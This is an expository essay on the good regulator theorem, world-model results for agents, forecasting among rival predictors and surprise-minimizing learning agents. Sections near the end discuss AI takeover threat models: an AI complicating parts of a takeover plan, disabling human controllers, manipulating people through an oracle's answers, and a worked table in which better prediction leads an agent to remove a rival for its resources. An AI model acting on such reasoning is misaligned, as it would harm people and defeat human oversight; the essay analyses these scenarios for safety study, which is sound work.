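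Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Besides the constant response, he objects that the proof assumes the regulator sees the state of the system directly, so a device that merely copies its input to its output can count as a model of a very complicated system. On his reading, Conant and Ashby proved that every simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state and then responds to it. The blog post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same distinction between behaviour and structure. A gardener who understands heat flow and one who follows a printed list may respond identically every day. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the main result correct but trivial.

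The measure of success has also drawn criticism because, as with Touchette and Lloyd's bound, a regulator can score well by making a bad result certain. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only some of the time, while one that does nothing counts as good because the streets are certain to fill. Others replied that "good" in the paper only meant good at keeping outcomes regular, and that one can measure the entropy of a variable that grows more random as the outcome gets worse. Minimizing that entropy then means getting the best results on average. The participant who proposed this conceded that the original proof does not work with it.

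Another objection is that the theorem leaves out ordinary control. In the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one critic pointed out that a room thermostat regulates without modelling or learning anything, and that the theorem's setup leaves out time. Conant and Ashby thought their result also covered devices that react to errors, but considered such devices inferior. A thermostat acts only after the temperature has moved, so some variation always remains. A cow does better. When ice-cold air blows past it, nerves in its skin sense the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. In principle, a regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can prevent all variation in the outcome. This is a good argument for sensing disturbances early, but the cow doesn't need anything like a weather model to do that.

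### When an agent must have a real model

Wentworth's repair has two stages. First, he separates what the regulator observes, X, from the state of the system, S, and replaces low entropy with high expected utility, which measures how good the outcomes are on average. The simplest optimal regulator then makes the same response to any two observations that leave the same probabilities for S, known as the posterior distribution. It behaves as if it had calculated the posterior and thrown away the observation. Wentworth was unsure whether this would hold for entropy, because the best response to one observation then depends on the responses to others. In the cellar, heating on cold days is optimal if the gardener also heats on every other day, because the cellar is then too warm every day and the entropy is zero. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved that it does hold,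 even if chance affects the outcome. This stage still concerns only the regulator's behaviour.

In the second stage, information arrives twice. The regulator sees X, stores some of it in a memory M, and then receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines the task. It has to choose its response from M and Y alone. Wentworth makes four assumptions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
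- It must carry information from the first moment to the second.
- Storage is costly, so it stores as little as it can without giving up optimality.
- The later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best response.

Under these conditions, M must correspond exactly to the posterior on S. A memory of minimum size does not distinguish two observations that lead to the same posterior, because the same strategy is best for both. The memory must distinguish observations that lead to different posteriors, because some task has a different best response for each.

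A scout inspects eight bridges, each as likely to be standing as not, and later has to tell a general whether he can cross. She needs to write down only one bit if she knows he will use the third bridge, but eight if he might use any of them. She never needs to record the colour of the paint. Her notes become a model of the bridges because she doesn't know which one the general will ask about.

The theorem's third condition is that memory is scarce, which makes it an odd theorem to cite in support of abundance. But only the first half of the proof uses that condition. The second half depends only on optimal decisions and varied tasks, so a scout with unlimited paper must still write down the state of all eight bridges, though she may also note the colour of the paint. Abundant memory therefore lets an agent keep extra information, but the agent must still hold the information in the posterior.

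Research on artificial life, which has produced many machines that do their jobs without an apparent model, offers a different repair. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, study an agent with internal states that acts on an environment and receives sensor readings from it. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The paper proves that the observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates correctly as readings come in and which always imply that its goal is met.

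The thermostat fits this account. Suppose a room gains a degree at each step while the heater is on and loses one while it is off, and the thermostat turns the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 19. When the heater is on, the observer can credit the thermostat with believing the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, at 20, 21 or 22. A reading of 20 would let a careful reasoner narrow this to a single temperature. The thermostat can't retain that detail because it has only two internal states, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget what it doesn't need.

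Their theorem applies even if the regulator is not optimal and cannot observe its whole environment, though it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. It is this general because the model is something an observer attributes to the agent, and the model can be trivial. The theorem covers a detective whose beliefs change with every clue as she eliminates suspects, but also a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion that a designer must always begin by building a model. An agent would be in the same position as the doorstop if its surroundings became so uniform that it no longer had to do anything.

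### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the most important result for highly capable systems. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the current state and the agent's action determine fixed probabilities for the next state. The agent sees the state fully, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

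From the choices of such an agent alone, one can calculate the probability P of any transition to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which half it pursues. To find out how often a stiff door opens, for example, one could give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can take one first action and then have the door open more than 50 times in 100 pushes, or take a different first action and have the door open 50 times or fewer. The agent's first action shows which option it is better placed to achieve. Repeating the test with other numbers shows where its choice switches. If it switches at about 70, the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. The method doesn't require looking inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

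The formula implies that if a transition has an even chance of happening and δ is 0.1, its probability can be recovered from the agent to within 0.105 when the goals have 51 steps, and to within 0.033 when they have 501. With 501 steps, the probability can be recovered to within 0.1 even from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. Competence at long tasks therefore requires accurate knowledge, even when the agent often fails. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, with δ at 0.1 and 51 steps, the error can be almost seven times the probability itself, so an agent could be highly competent by this standard and know almost nothing about rare disasters.

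Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training, the agents could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals they could handle. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because their average performance was good.

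A second theorem covers agents whose goals must be met right after the first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices provide no useful information about the probabilities. Getting that information therefore requires an agent that can do longer tasks. Richens and colleagues criticize Conant and Ashby on the same ground as Wentworth does, and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. For their own result, they claim only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

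### A theorem about simple records

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) uses no long goals and judges a regulator by a single run. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given record. A million zeros have very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Let Δ be the complexity of the world's output with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. Ruffini says the regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the shortest description of the world, and he measures the model by M, the number of bits saved.

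He then assumes that programs are less likely the longer they are, with each extra bit halving the probability. Given the regulated record, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is at most

C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If the regulator shares ten bits fewer with the world, this upper limit is about a thousand times lower. The proof treats world and regulator as deterministic programs that interact with nothing else for a fixed number of steps. It does not need linear equations, a perfect regulator or any particular design. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Ruffini suggests estimating the gap with compression software.

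Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it very unlikely that the regulator shares little with the world. Blunt suppression is a problem for this conclusion. Suppose a noisy machine's output would fill a million bits, and a regulator holds down its off button. The gap is almost a million bits, but M can't exceed the length of the regulator's program, which is very short. Under Ruffini's limit, the off-button explanation has a tiny probability. As he notes, however, that probability is conditional only on the regulated record, and the run without the regulator gives only a minimum for the world's complexity. The silent record alone gives no reason to suspect a complicated machine, but anyone who has heard the machine running knows it is complicated and can explain the silence by the off button.

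A large gap is therefore weak evidence of a model if a simple intervention could have produced the gap. A small gap may also be uninformative. Ruffini warns that a world whose output is simple without regulation will produce a small gap, and a world that somebody had already homogenized would fit that description.

### Adapting to a system or changing it

Conant and Ashby's theorem assumes a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities, so we can't use it to decide whether the regulator should change them. Suppose the gardener could abolish cold days. She could then leave the greenhouse vents open all year, without a thermometer or a forecast, and the greenhouse would always be at the right temperature. Before the change, a mapping with two responses achieved zero entropy, and afterwards a mapping with one does, so both count as good regulation. Conant and Ashby did allow the probabilities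 to drift slowly, in which case the mapping has to change with them, whether nature or the gardener causes the drift.

One way round this is to count suppression as a response. The gardener would then have a fourth option, a machine that turns any day into a mild one and always leaves the greenhouse right. Running it every day is a constant mapping with zero entropy, so under the theorem it is as good as watching the weather. The theorem defines "simplest" narrowly. If the word had its everyday meaning of needing the fewest parts or the least information, the machine might even come out ahead of modelling, because the gardener would no longer need to know the weather.

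A simpler system can permit a simpler regulator. A regulator that works from a list needs up to sixteen entries for sixteen kinds of disturbance, but at most four for four kinds. The internal model principle, a more rigorous relative of the good regulator theorem used in control engineering, supports the same point. Ruffini explains that for certain linear systems, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. To cancel a steady hum, for example, it needs an oscillator at the hum's frequency. If someone repairs the source of the hum, the controller no longer needs the oscillator. But this is a reason to simplify the system only if the oscillator or the longer list is a significant burden, and abundant computation and memory make that less likely.

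### Variety that makes no difference

An agent does not need to model or suppress variety that has no effect on the outcome, and most of the world's variety is of this kind. The weather has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but if the gardener opens the vents on mild and hot days alike, she needs only the 0.81 bits that tell her whether the day is cold. The other 0.69 bits distinguish mild days from hot ones, which makes no difference to the greenhouse. The birds overhead and the shapes of the clouds could add hundreds of bits to a full description of the day without giving her any more work.

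Sometimes variety affects the outcome without changing the best response. A reply to one commenter's summary of Wentworth's result pointed out that information about S can be relevant to the task without changing the optimal strategy, in which case the agent doesn't need to store it. A forecast is then useless, as it is to a driver who always wears a seat belt, and only suppression or buffering can make the outcome steadier. Modelling is therefore an alternative to suppression only when the agent can offset the variety by changing its response.

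How much variety matters also depends on the agent's goals. The scout needs one bit for a general with fixed plans and eight for a general who might do anything. An agent that must be ready for many different tasks has to model more of the world, but it also has more to gain from simplifying it. An agent may also destroy variety that makes no difference to it. For example, a farmer who doesn't care about wildflowers will plough them up if they grow where the wheat should go.

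### Does a capable system prefer to model?

Richens and colleagues' result provides the best argument that abundant predictive capacity removes the incentive to homogenize the world. An agent that is competent at many long tasks must already have learned how its environment usually behaves, so using that knowledge to anticipate events may take little extra effort. Such an agent would save little modelling work by simplifying the world. The argument also has the advantage of resting on competence, which matters more to control than computation alone.

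The model covers every action in every state, including actions that suppress variety, so the agent can use it for suppression, as Farazmand and Sapsis's controller used its predictions. The theorem guarantees least about rare events, which may be the ones an agent most wants to prevent.

Richens and colleagues infer that agents can be reliably competent at long tasks only in domains whose workings they can feasibly learn. In other domains, they expect agents to have to learn as they go, only as fast as the environment responds. An agent in such a domain could gather more data, or it could standardize the domain until it became easier to learn, like the warehouse with boxes of one size. The theorem holds the environment's behaviour fixed, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to gather data rather than standardize.

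The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can undo whatever it does, also excludes the most serious cases of homogenization. Under this assumption the agent can drain a marsh and refill it, but it can't drive a species to extinction, because no later action would bring the species back. The theorem therefore doesn't cover what a capable agent would do when it could remove a source of variety permanently. It also doesn't cover an environment whose behaviour changes because somebody else in it is learning from what the agent does.

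## When other agents also predict

A storm doesn't change course because someone has forecast it. Most of the disturbances discussed so far are like this, so an agent that learns to predict them keeps the benefit. But people, firms and AI systems can notice that an agent is predicting them and change what they do. A rival has a reason to become less predictable, and even people who wish the agent no harm may behave differently once they hear its forecast.

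### Rivals that randomize

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The matcher wins if both coins show the same side, and the evader wins if they differ. The evader does worse if she is predictable. If she shows heads 60 per cent of the time, a matcher who notices can always show heads and win 60 per cent of the rounds. If she alternates between heads and tails, he can win every round.

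The evader might instead try to out-think the matcher. *Game Theory of Mind*, a paper on how players model one another, ranks policies by depth of reasoning, where the best reply to a policy of order k is the policy of order k + 1. In matching pennies, these replies form a cycle. If the evader is known to favour heads, the matcher will show heads. An evader who expects this will show tails, a matcher who expects tails will show tails too, and an evader who expects that will go back to heads. A matcher who reasons one step further than the evader wins, but one who reasons three steps further loses. Extra computation helps the matcher only if the evader's past play contains some evidence of how many steps she reasons.

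The evader can remove that evidence by tossing her coin. If the matcher shows heads with probability q, he wins with probability q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½, which is one half for every q. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss their coins. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. In terms of the law of requisite variety, the matcher's response carries no information about the evader's choice, however much he computes.

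This holds only if the coin is fair and the matcher can't see it before he chooses. Real rivals may take a long time to become that random. In *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, simulated players who learned from experience took more rounds to settle in games where every stable solution involves randomizing, so the simulations ran for 20,000 rounds. A good predictor could exploit such learners before they settle.

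Rivals can also hide what they have already decided. A commenter on Sotala's post listed encryption, buried treasure, squid ink and lying as ways of complicating an environment to thwart adversaries. Ordinary encryption mostly relies on the codebreaker having too little computing power, so abundant computation threatens it. A one-time pad does not have this weakness, because it combines each message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Someone who intercepts the encrypted message without the key learns nothing about its contents except their length.

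However, an agent that randomizes may have to take the worse option much of the time. Suppose a smuggler crosses a river every night. The bridge earns him 3 and the ford earns him 1, but he earns nothing if he meets the patrol, which can guard only one crossing. If the patrol learns any pattern he follows, his best plan is to choose at random each night, with a one-in-four chance of taking the bridge. He then averages 0.75 a night wherever the patrol waits. The patrol can't tell which crossing he will use on any given night, but he takes the poorer route three nights out of four.

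More computation will not push the smuggler below 0.75, but a second patrol would stop him without predicting anything, and so would making the ford impassable and guarding the bridge. An agent facing a random rival is therefore in much the same position as one facing weather beyond the prediction horizon. Unlike the weather, though, the smuggler randomizes because the patrol is good at spotting patterns, so better prediction can make a rival less predictable.

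### Forecasts that people hear

Even without an adversary, a forecast may fail because people believe it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public forecast could still be correct. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains their answer by writing P for the published forecast of a price and p for the price that results:

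p = R(P).

The function R describes how the market responds to a public forecast P. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, meaning that P is a fixed point of R.

For example, suppose farmers who expect a price of P grow enough to make the actual price 100 − 0.6P. They now expect 50, so a forecaster who keeps her forecast private can correctly predict 70. If she publishes 70 and they believe her, they plant more and the price falls to 58. But if she publishes 62.5 and they believe her, they plant enough to make the price 62.5.

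Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded. Suppose there is only one price, and it always stays between 0 and 100. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100 cannot be too low. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the price minus the forecast goes from positive (or zero) to negative (or zero). Because R has no jumps, this difference must be zero for at least one forecast.

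The proof fails without continuity. For example, if a restaurant's customers all come when they hear it will be less than 60 per cent full, and all stay at home otherwise, no published forecast can be correct. A forecast of 30 per cent would fill the restaurant, and one of 80 per cent would leave it empty. If the customers had different thresholds, their combined response could be nearly smooth, and a correct forecast could exist again.

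To find the correct forecast, the forecaster has to know R, including how many people will believe her. If half the farmers ignore the forecast of 62.5 and go on expecting 50, the price will be 66.25, and she should have published about 65.4. Palacio-Vera points out that public forecasters may never discover the correct figure even if it exists. In a model of exchange under uncertainty, Jordan (1980), *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, and more data would not help where no correct forecast exists.

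Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be crowded. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors who join a bank run. People in the model revise their expectations after each error. If a significant share are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people believe her. If all of them are trackers and they fully believe her, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one could have been, because publicly forecasting a bank run would itself start one.

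Trackers therefore give a trusted forecaster a very easy way to suppress variety. When several outcomes are possible, she can announce one and everyone will act accordingly. Predicting well is likely to win her that trust, so greater predictive capacity may increase her ability to make people behave alike. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post made the related point that an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, can still act on the world by giving whatever answers lead people to further its aims. An agent that keeps its forecasts secret avoids these effects, at least until people infer the forecasts from its actions.

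### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Some limits on prediction apply to any predictor that is part of the world it predicts. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, studied "inference devices", which include equipment for observing, predicting and remembering. A user sets up the device with a yes-or-no question, and it eventually answers. The device infers a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

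No device can infer everything. Suppose someone asks a computer whether its own screen will show "no" at ten o'clock, and takes whatever the screen shows at ten as the computer's answer. If the screen shows "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it shows "yes", the correct answer was "no", so the computer is wrong either way. This holds even if the computer has unlimited computing power, its program contains the correct answer, and the universe has no chaos or quantum effects.

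A second computer could easily answer the question about the first one's screen, and Wolpert says that such limits are often irrelevant in practice, because for any single quantity there is some device that can infer it. His theorem about pairs of devices matters more here. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates it with Bob and Alice. Bob is asked whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at a certain time, and Alice is asked whether Bob will *not* be thinking "yes" at that time. If Bob correctly answers yes, then Alice is thinking "yes" and is wrong. If he correctly answers no, then Alice is thinking "no" and is also wrong. Bob and Alice therefore cannot both be right, just as two players of matching pennies cannot both win.

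By the theorem, two devices can't infer each other if they are "distinguishable", meaning that no setup of one rules out any setup of the other. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the rest. The condition is essential because two devices can infer each other when one's setup partly controls the other's. An agent that wants to perfectly predict a rival that is also predicting it may therefore have a reason to reduce the rival's independence. In Wolpert's earlier paper, a device that must reproduce another's answers for every setup has a similar choice. It can either force the other device into each setup or learn the setup through some physical contact.

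This is a weak reason for suppression, though. The theorem rules out guaranteed answers to every question, which rivals rarely need. Two companies can each forecast the other's prices to within one per cent and profit from it. The theorem also allows one agent to infer all the others, provided they can't infer it.

### Computation on both sides

The reply from abundant computation compares a growing computer with an unchanging world. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) challenges that comparison. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, the world is bigger than the agent, and the agent may be unable to learn a fixed optimal solution and should keep adapting an approximate one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that a small agent can't store everything, so it must choose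 well what to take in, keep and discard.

Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on training agents with learned simulators, gives two of their reasons. More computation lets people sense the world in finer detail, and it leads them to deploy more complex agents, which a simulator of the world must also simulate. The second reason is stronger, because new agents can create new disturbances, while an agent can ignore finer detail that doesn't affect its results.

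Abundant computation may not make other computing agents easier to predict. Suppose an agent owns ten per cent of the world's computation. To simulate everything the other owners' machines do, at full speed and without shortcuts, it would need nine times as much as it has. That ratio stays the same if everyone's computation grows a thousandfold. An agent with 90 per cent would need only a ninth of its capacity. An agent's share of computation therefore matters more than the total when it predicts other computing agents, and one agent's share can grow only if others' shares shrink.

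*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) makes a similar comparison in a mathematical model of learning. In a "small" world, the agent's memory grows faster than the complexity of its surroundings, and its losses eventually fall. In a "big" world, memory grows no faster than complexity, so the agent doesn't gain memory for each state of the world it must learn about. Learning can then become harder even as the agent's total memory grows.

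Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent inside its environment is constrained no matter how much capacity it has. Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that change according to the colours of their eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so an agent could be a finite pattern in it, and a finite pattern always has less capacity than the grid around it. They also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But they gave the agent the goal of making its own behaviour ever more complex while keeping it predictable from experience, and this second result depends on that goal, which a thermostat, for example, doesn't have.

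The big world hypothesis is most convincing for markets, cyber security and other settings with many agents whose capacity grows together. It is much less convincing for a river or a field, where faster computers don't create more disturbances. Even where the hypothesis holds, an agent rarely needs a full simulation. For example, a bank can estimate a borrower's chance of default without reproducing the borrower's thoughts.

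### When one side is much stronger

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the chess program Stockfish 17 to show how little a forecaster may need to know. A weaker player can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Randomizing wouldn't save the weaker player, because most random moves in chess are bad. Randomizing protects a player only when several options are about equally good. In matching pennies, a child flipping a fair coin can win half the rounds on average against any superintelligence, but few real contests allow this.

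Sotala made an exception for such contests when he proposed that agents would tend to simplify their environment. An agent that thinks it handles complexity better than its competitors has an incentive to keep the complexity or add to it. Suppose a complication makes the agent lose 1 unit through extra computing and mistakes, but makes its rival lose 5. If the agent gains whatever its rival loses, adding the complication leaves it 4 units better off. If more abundant computation reduces the agent's own loss to 0.1, it ends up 4.9 units better off. The reply from abundant computation is incomplete without a positive reason to prefer a varied world, and this advantage over rivals is one such reason.

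This exception has limits. Sotala also notes that Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game, partly in the hope of getting lucky. So a player who is comfortably ahead may prefer a simple position, even if she is better at complicated ones, because she could lose her lead through bad luck. The exception also doesn't protect every kind of variety, since decoys and encrypted messages confuse a rival more than wildflowers do. And the agent gains nothing from confusing a rival once the rival is gone.

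Sotala doubts that an AI system trying to take over would gain much by complicating the whole world, which is already so complicated that even a superintelligence would struggle to make a takeover plan reliable. The system might still complicate the parts of its plan that an opponent could foresee and block. Sotala suggests that humans could use complexity too, through "active honeypots", defences that make the human response much harder to model. An AI system might have to eliminate these defences before a takeover, and so reveal itself.

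The weaker side has another advantage if it is closer to the events. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post objected to the idea of steering a chaotic system with tiny pushes, pointing out that other controllers may be steering it too. If they have faster feedback, they can cancel a push even with much less intelligence than the distant predictor, as long as the push doesn't disable them. They can also base decisions on randomness that the predictor can't influence, such as the last digits of a measurement from an isolated chaotic system. The predictor then can't plan a push around their responses.

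A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a deviation doubles at every step. Without opposition, a push of one unit grows to about 1,000 units after ten steps. Now suppose a local controller removes three quarters of the deviation after each doubling, which it can do without information about who pushed or why. The deviation then halves at each step, and after ten steps about a thousandth of a unit is left.

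The commenter allowed that the predictor could get round this defence by planting something in the system that repairs itself and keeps working towards the goal, which would give the predictor fast local feedback too. It could also disable the controllers. Subtle influence at a distance is therefore difficult when others resist, which gives a strong agent a reason to remove them. According to another comment in the discussion, limits on precise influence do little to constrain an AI system that is simply destructive.

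### Why an agent might remove a rival

An agent that removes a rival makes its environment less varied, but it may have little interest in predictability. It might want to end a threat or take the land, energy or machines the rival uses. These motives come from the older instrumental goals of self-preservation and acquiring resources, and they don't require malice. Similarly, a landowner who clears a forest for solar panels makes the land more uniform, but may only want the electricity.

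Abundant prediction most clearly weakens the desire for predictability. If an agent can already anticipate neighbours who aren't trying to evade it, making them more regular saves it little effort. But the agent still has an incentive to suppress a rival that randomizes, because prediction doesn't work against it.

Prediction does not weaken the resource motive. Knowing exactly how a farmer will use a field next year does not let the agent use it. Prediction might even strengthen the motive by helping the agent find more valuable uses for the land.

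Predicting a threatening rival well could make an agent either less or more inclined to remove it. An agent that foresees an attack can prepare for it, and one that can tell when a promise is sincere can make agreements that it would otherwise be foolish to trust. Both abilities are reasons to leave the rival alone. But the agent may also learn where the rival's defences are weak and how the rival would retaliate, which makes removing it less risky.

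An invented example combines these effects. Suppose a rival left in place has a 10 per cent chance of attacking successfully, in which case the agent would lose 100. If the agent tries to remove the rival, it loses 4 and has a 20 per cent chance of failing and losing another 100. Better prediction cuts both chances to 1 per cent. The table gives the agent's expected losses over its whole future, including the value of any resources it forgoes by leaving the rival in place.

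| Situation | Cost of leaving the rival | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prediction, no resources to gain | 10 | 24 |
| Good prediction, no resources to gain | 1 | 5 |
| Poor prediction, resources worth 6 | 16 | 24 |
| Good prediction, resources worth 6 | 7 | 5 |

If the agent cares only about the threat, it leaves the rival alone in both cases. If it also wants the rival's resources, better prediction leads it to remove the rival, which the risk of a failed attack had previously protected. Other figures would give other results, but the example shows that better prediction can reduce the threat a rival poses and still make the agent more likely to attack it.

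The rival may also understand this. If it expects the agent to know all its plans soon, it has a reason to attack early, hide or randomize, and any of these would increase the agent's loss from leaving it in place. The rival could also make itself useful through trade. If that trade were worth 3 to the agent, the loss from leaving the rival in place would fall from 7 to 4 in the last row, and the agent would leave it alone.

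An agent that predicts people well might manipulate them instead of removing them. Heninger and Johnson point out that manipulation is easier when the manipulator can predict how a person will respond to what it shows or tells them. They hope that chaos in the brain makes this harder. One commenter added that if an AI system had to keep correcting its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to undo it. But where manipulation works, it can make people's behaviour more uniform while leaving them and their property in place.

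## What happened when prediction improved in machines and institutions

By the arguments so far, better prediction could lead an agent either to leave its surroundings alone or to simplify them more. Studies of learning agents, robots, farmers and governments give some evidence about which happens. The effect of prediction is hard to isolate, though, because in most of these cases the law, the price of equipment or the agent's own goal matters just as much.

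### The dark room

The simplest cases are agents whose only goal is to avoid surprise. In information theory, the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. An observation with a probability of one in eight, for example, has a surprise of three bits. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act and learn in ways that keep their surprise low in the long run. (Free energy here is a statistical quantity, an upper limit on surprise that an organism can estimate from its own sensations.)

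Critics object that an animal built to reduce surprise should find a dark, unchanging room and never come out. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that the limited appeal of such a life shows that perception and action do more than reduce surprise. The dark room is an extreme case of a simplified environment, but an agent that retreats into one doesn't make the rest of the world less varied.

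Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) answered the critics in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation. Thornton, who speaks as an information theorist, sets out a dilemma. If agents only count how often each raw sensation occurs, the dark room is their best choice. If they can interpret their sensations in any way, the problem disappears, but the claim that they minimize surprise may become true by definition.

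Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model, m, as well as its sensations, s. In a dark room the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), is zero, but the quantity that matters is the average surprise given the model, which he writes H(s | m). If an animal's model gives an hour of darkness a probability of one in a thousand, each dark hour surprises it by about ten bits, and it does better to leave. A cave animal whose model makes darkness almost certain is hardly surprised by it and stays, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

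Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, accepts most of this but worries that the free-energy principle fits too many ways of life to explain any one of them. The same worry applies to homogenization. Someone locked in a cellar soon predicts the darkness accurately and still wants to get out, so the "expectation" in Friston's reply is a preference. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* even counts an inborn aversion to dehydration as a prior belief. The principle alone therefore does not settle whether an agent will want a uniform world, which depends on the surroundings that evolution or a designer has built it to expect.

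Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give a second answer in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that wants to keep surprise low over a long period has to learn how the world works, so it should leave the dark room and explore, even though this raises its surprise for a while. Their mathematics includes a term for expected information gain, which rewards the agent for visiting places that are likely to change its beliefs. They were replying to Sun and Firestone, who had objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which seem to bring no such benefit later. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain those cases in detail.

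This curiosity protects variety only for a time, because the expected gain from exploring shrinks as the agent learns. Once the agent has nothing left to learn about a forest, it may as well go back to the dark room or cut the forest down, unless it prefers forests for some other reason.

### Agents rewarded for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the avoidance of surprise into a training method. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. During each attempt at a task, a statistical model p keeps a record of the states the agent has met so far. The reward for reaching the next state s is

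r = log p(s),

which is high for familiar states and low for unusual ones.

This rewards low variety, even when the variety is predictable. If a lamp alternates between on and off at each step, the model records only that it has been on half the time, so the agent loses one bit of reward per step. The agent can recover that reward by breaking the lamp, but not by forecasting it perfectly.

Berseth and colleagues tested the method in environments that grow disordered if the agent does nothing. In the video game Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player clears them by completing rows, the agent learned near-perfect play without seeing the score. The estimated entropy of its states was 11.9 units lower than that of an agent acting at random, while an agent rewarded for novelty ended 1.5 units higher. The reduction was 43.1 units in the shooting game *DefendTheLine* and 2.9 units in *Berzerk*,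 an older game that was much more stable by the same measure.

Clearing rows in Tetris made the board less varied, but the agents did not always reduce surprise by simplifying their surroundings. In another shooting game, the agent learned to dodge fireballs, which kept coming. Simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent learned to search for a door to a room the enemies could not enter. It discovered this strategy only with an added reward for exploration, and the strategy led to more surprise early on but much less later.

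Berseth and colleagues made a comparison that bears on whether better models lead to less stabilizing. They gave some agents a neural network that compressed images into a few informative numbers, and measured their surprise from those numbers. In three of the tasks, these agents learned the stabilizing behaviour faster. But the network summarized states rather than forecasting them, and it changed what counted as surprising, so these agents differed from the others in their goal as well as their knowledge.

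### Watching the goat or fencing it in

Berseth and colleagues' method treats an agent's observations as the whole state, so an agent with a limited view can satisfy its reward by looking away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to prevent this by giving the agent beliefs about things it could not currently see. In their example, a goat wanders out of view. An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the goat has a reason to find it, and perhaps to build a fence around it.

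Write q for the agent's current belief, a set of probabilities for where things are, and q̄ for the average of its beliefs so far in the attempt. Rhinehart and colleagues compared several rewards, including these:

- The *certainty* reward is −H(q), so the agent loses reward only for being unsure.
- The *niche creation* reward is the average of log q̄ under the current belief. It penalizes the agent for uncertainty and also for change.
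- The reward for their main method, IC2, is minus the divergence of q from q̄. It penalizes the agent when its current belief differs from its usual one, and includes a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration.

To see why the choice matters so much, suppose the goat walks round eight places in a fixed order, spending equal time in each. One agent knows only that the goat is in one of the eight, and another always knows where it is. The table gives the long-run reward per step in bits, first with the goat free and then with it fenced in at a known place.

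| Reward | Goat free, agent can't track it | Goat free, agent predicts it perfectly | Goat fenced in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −3 | −3 | 0 |
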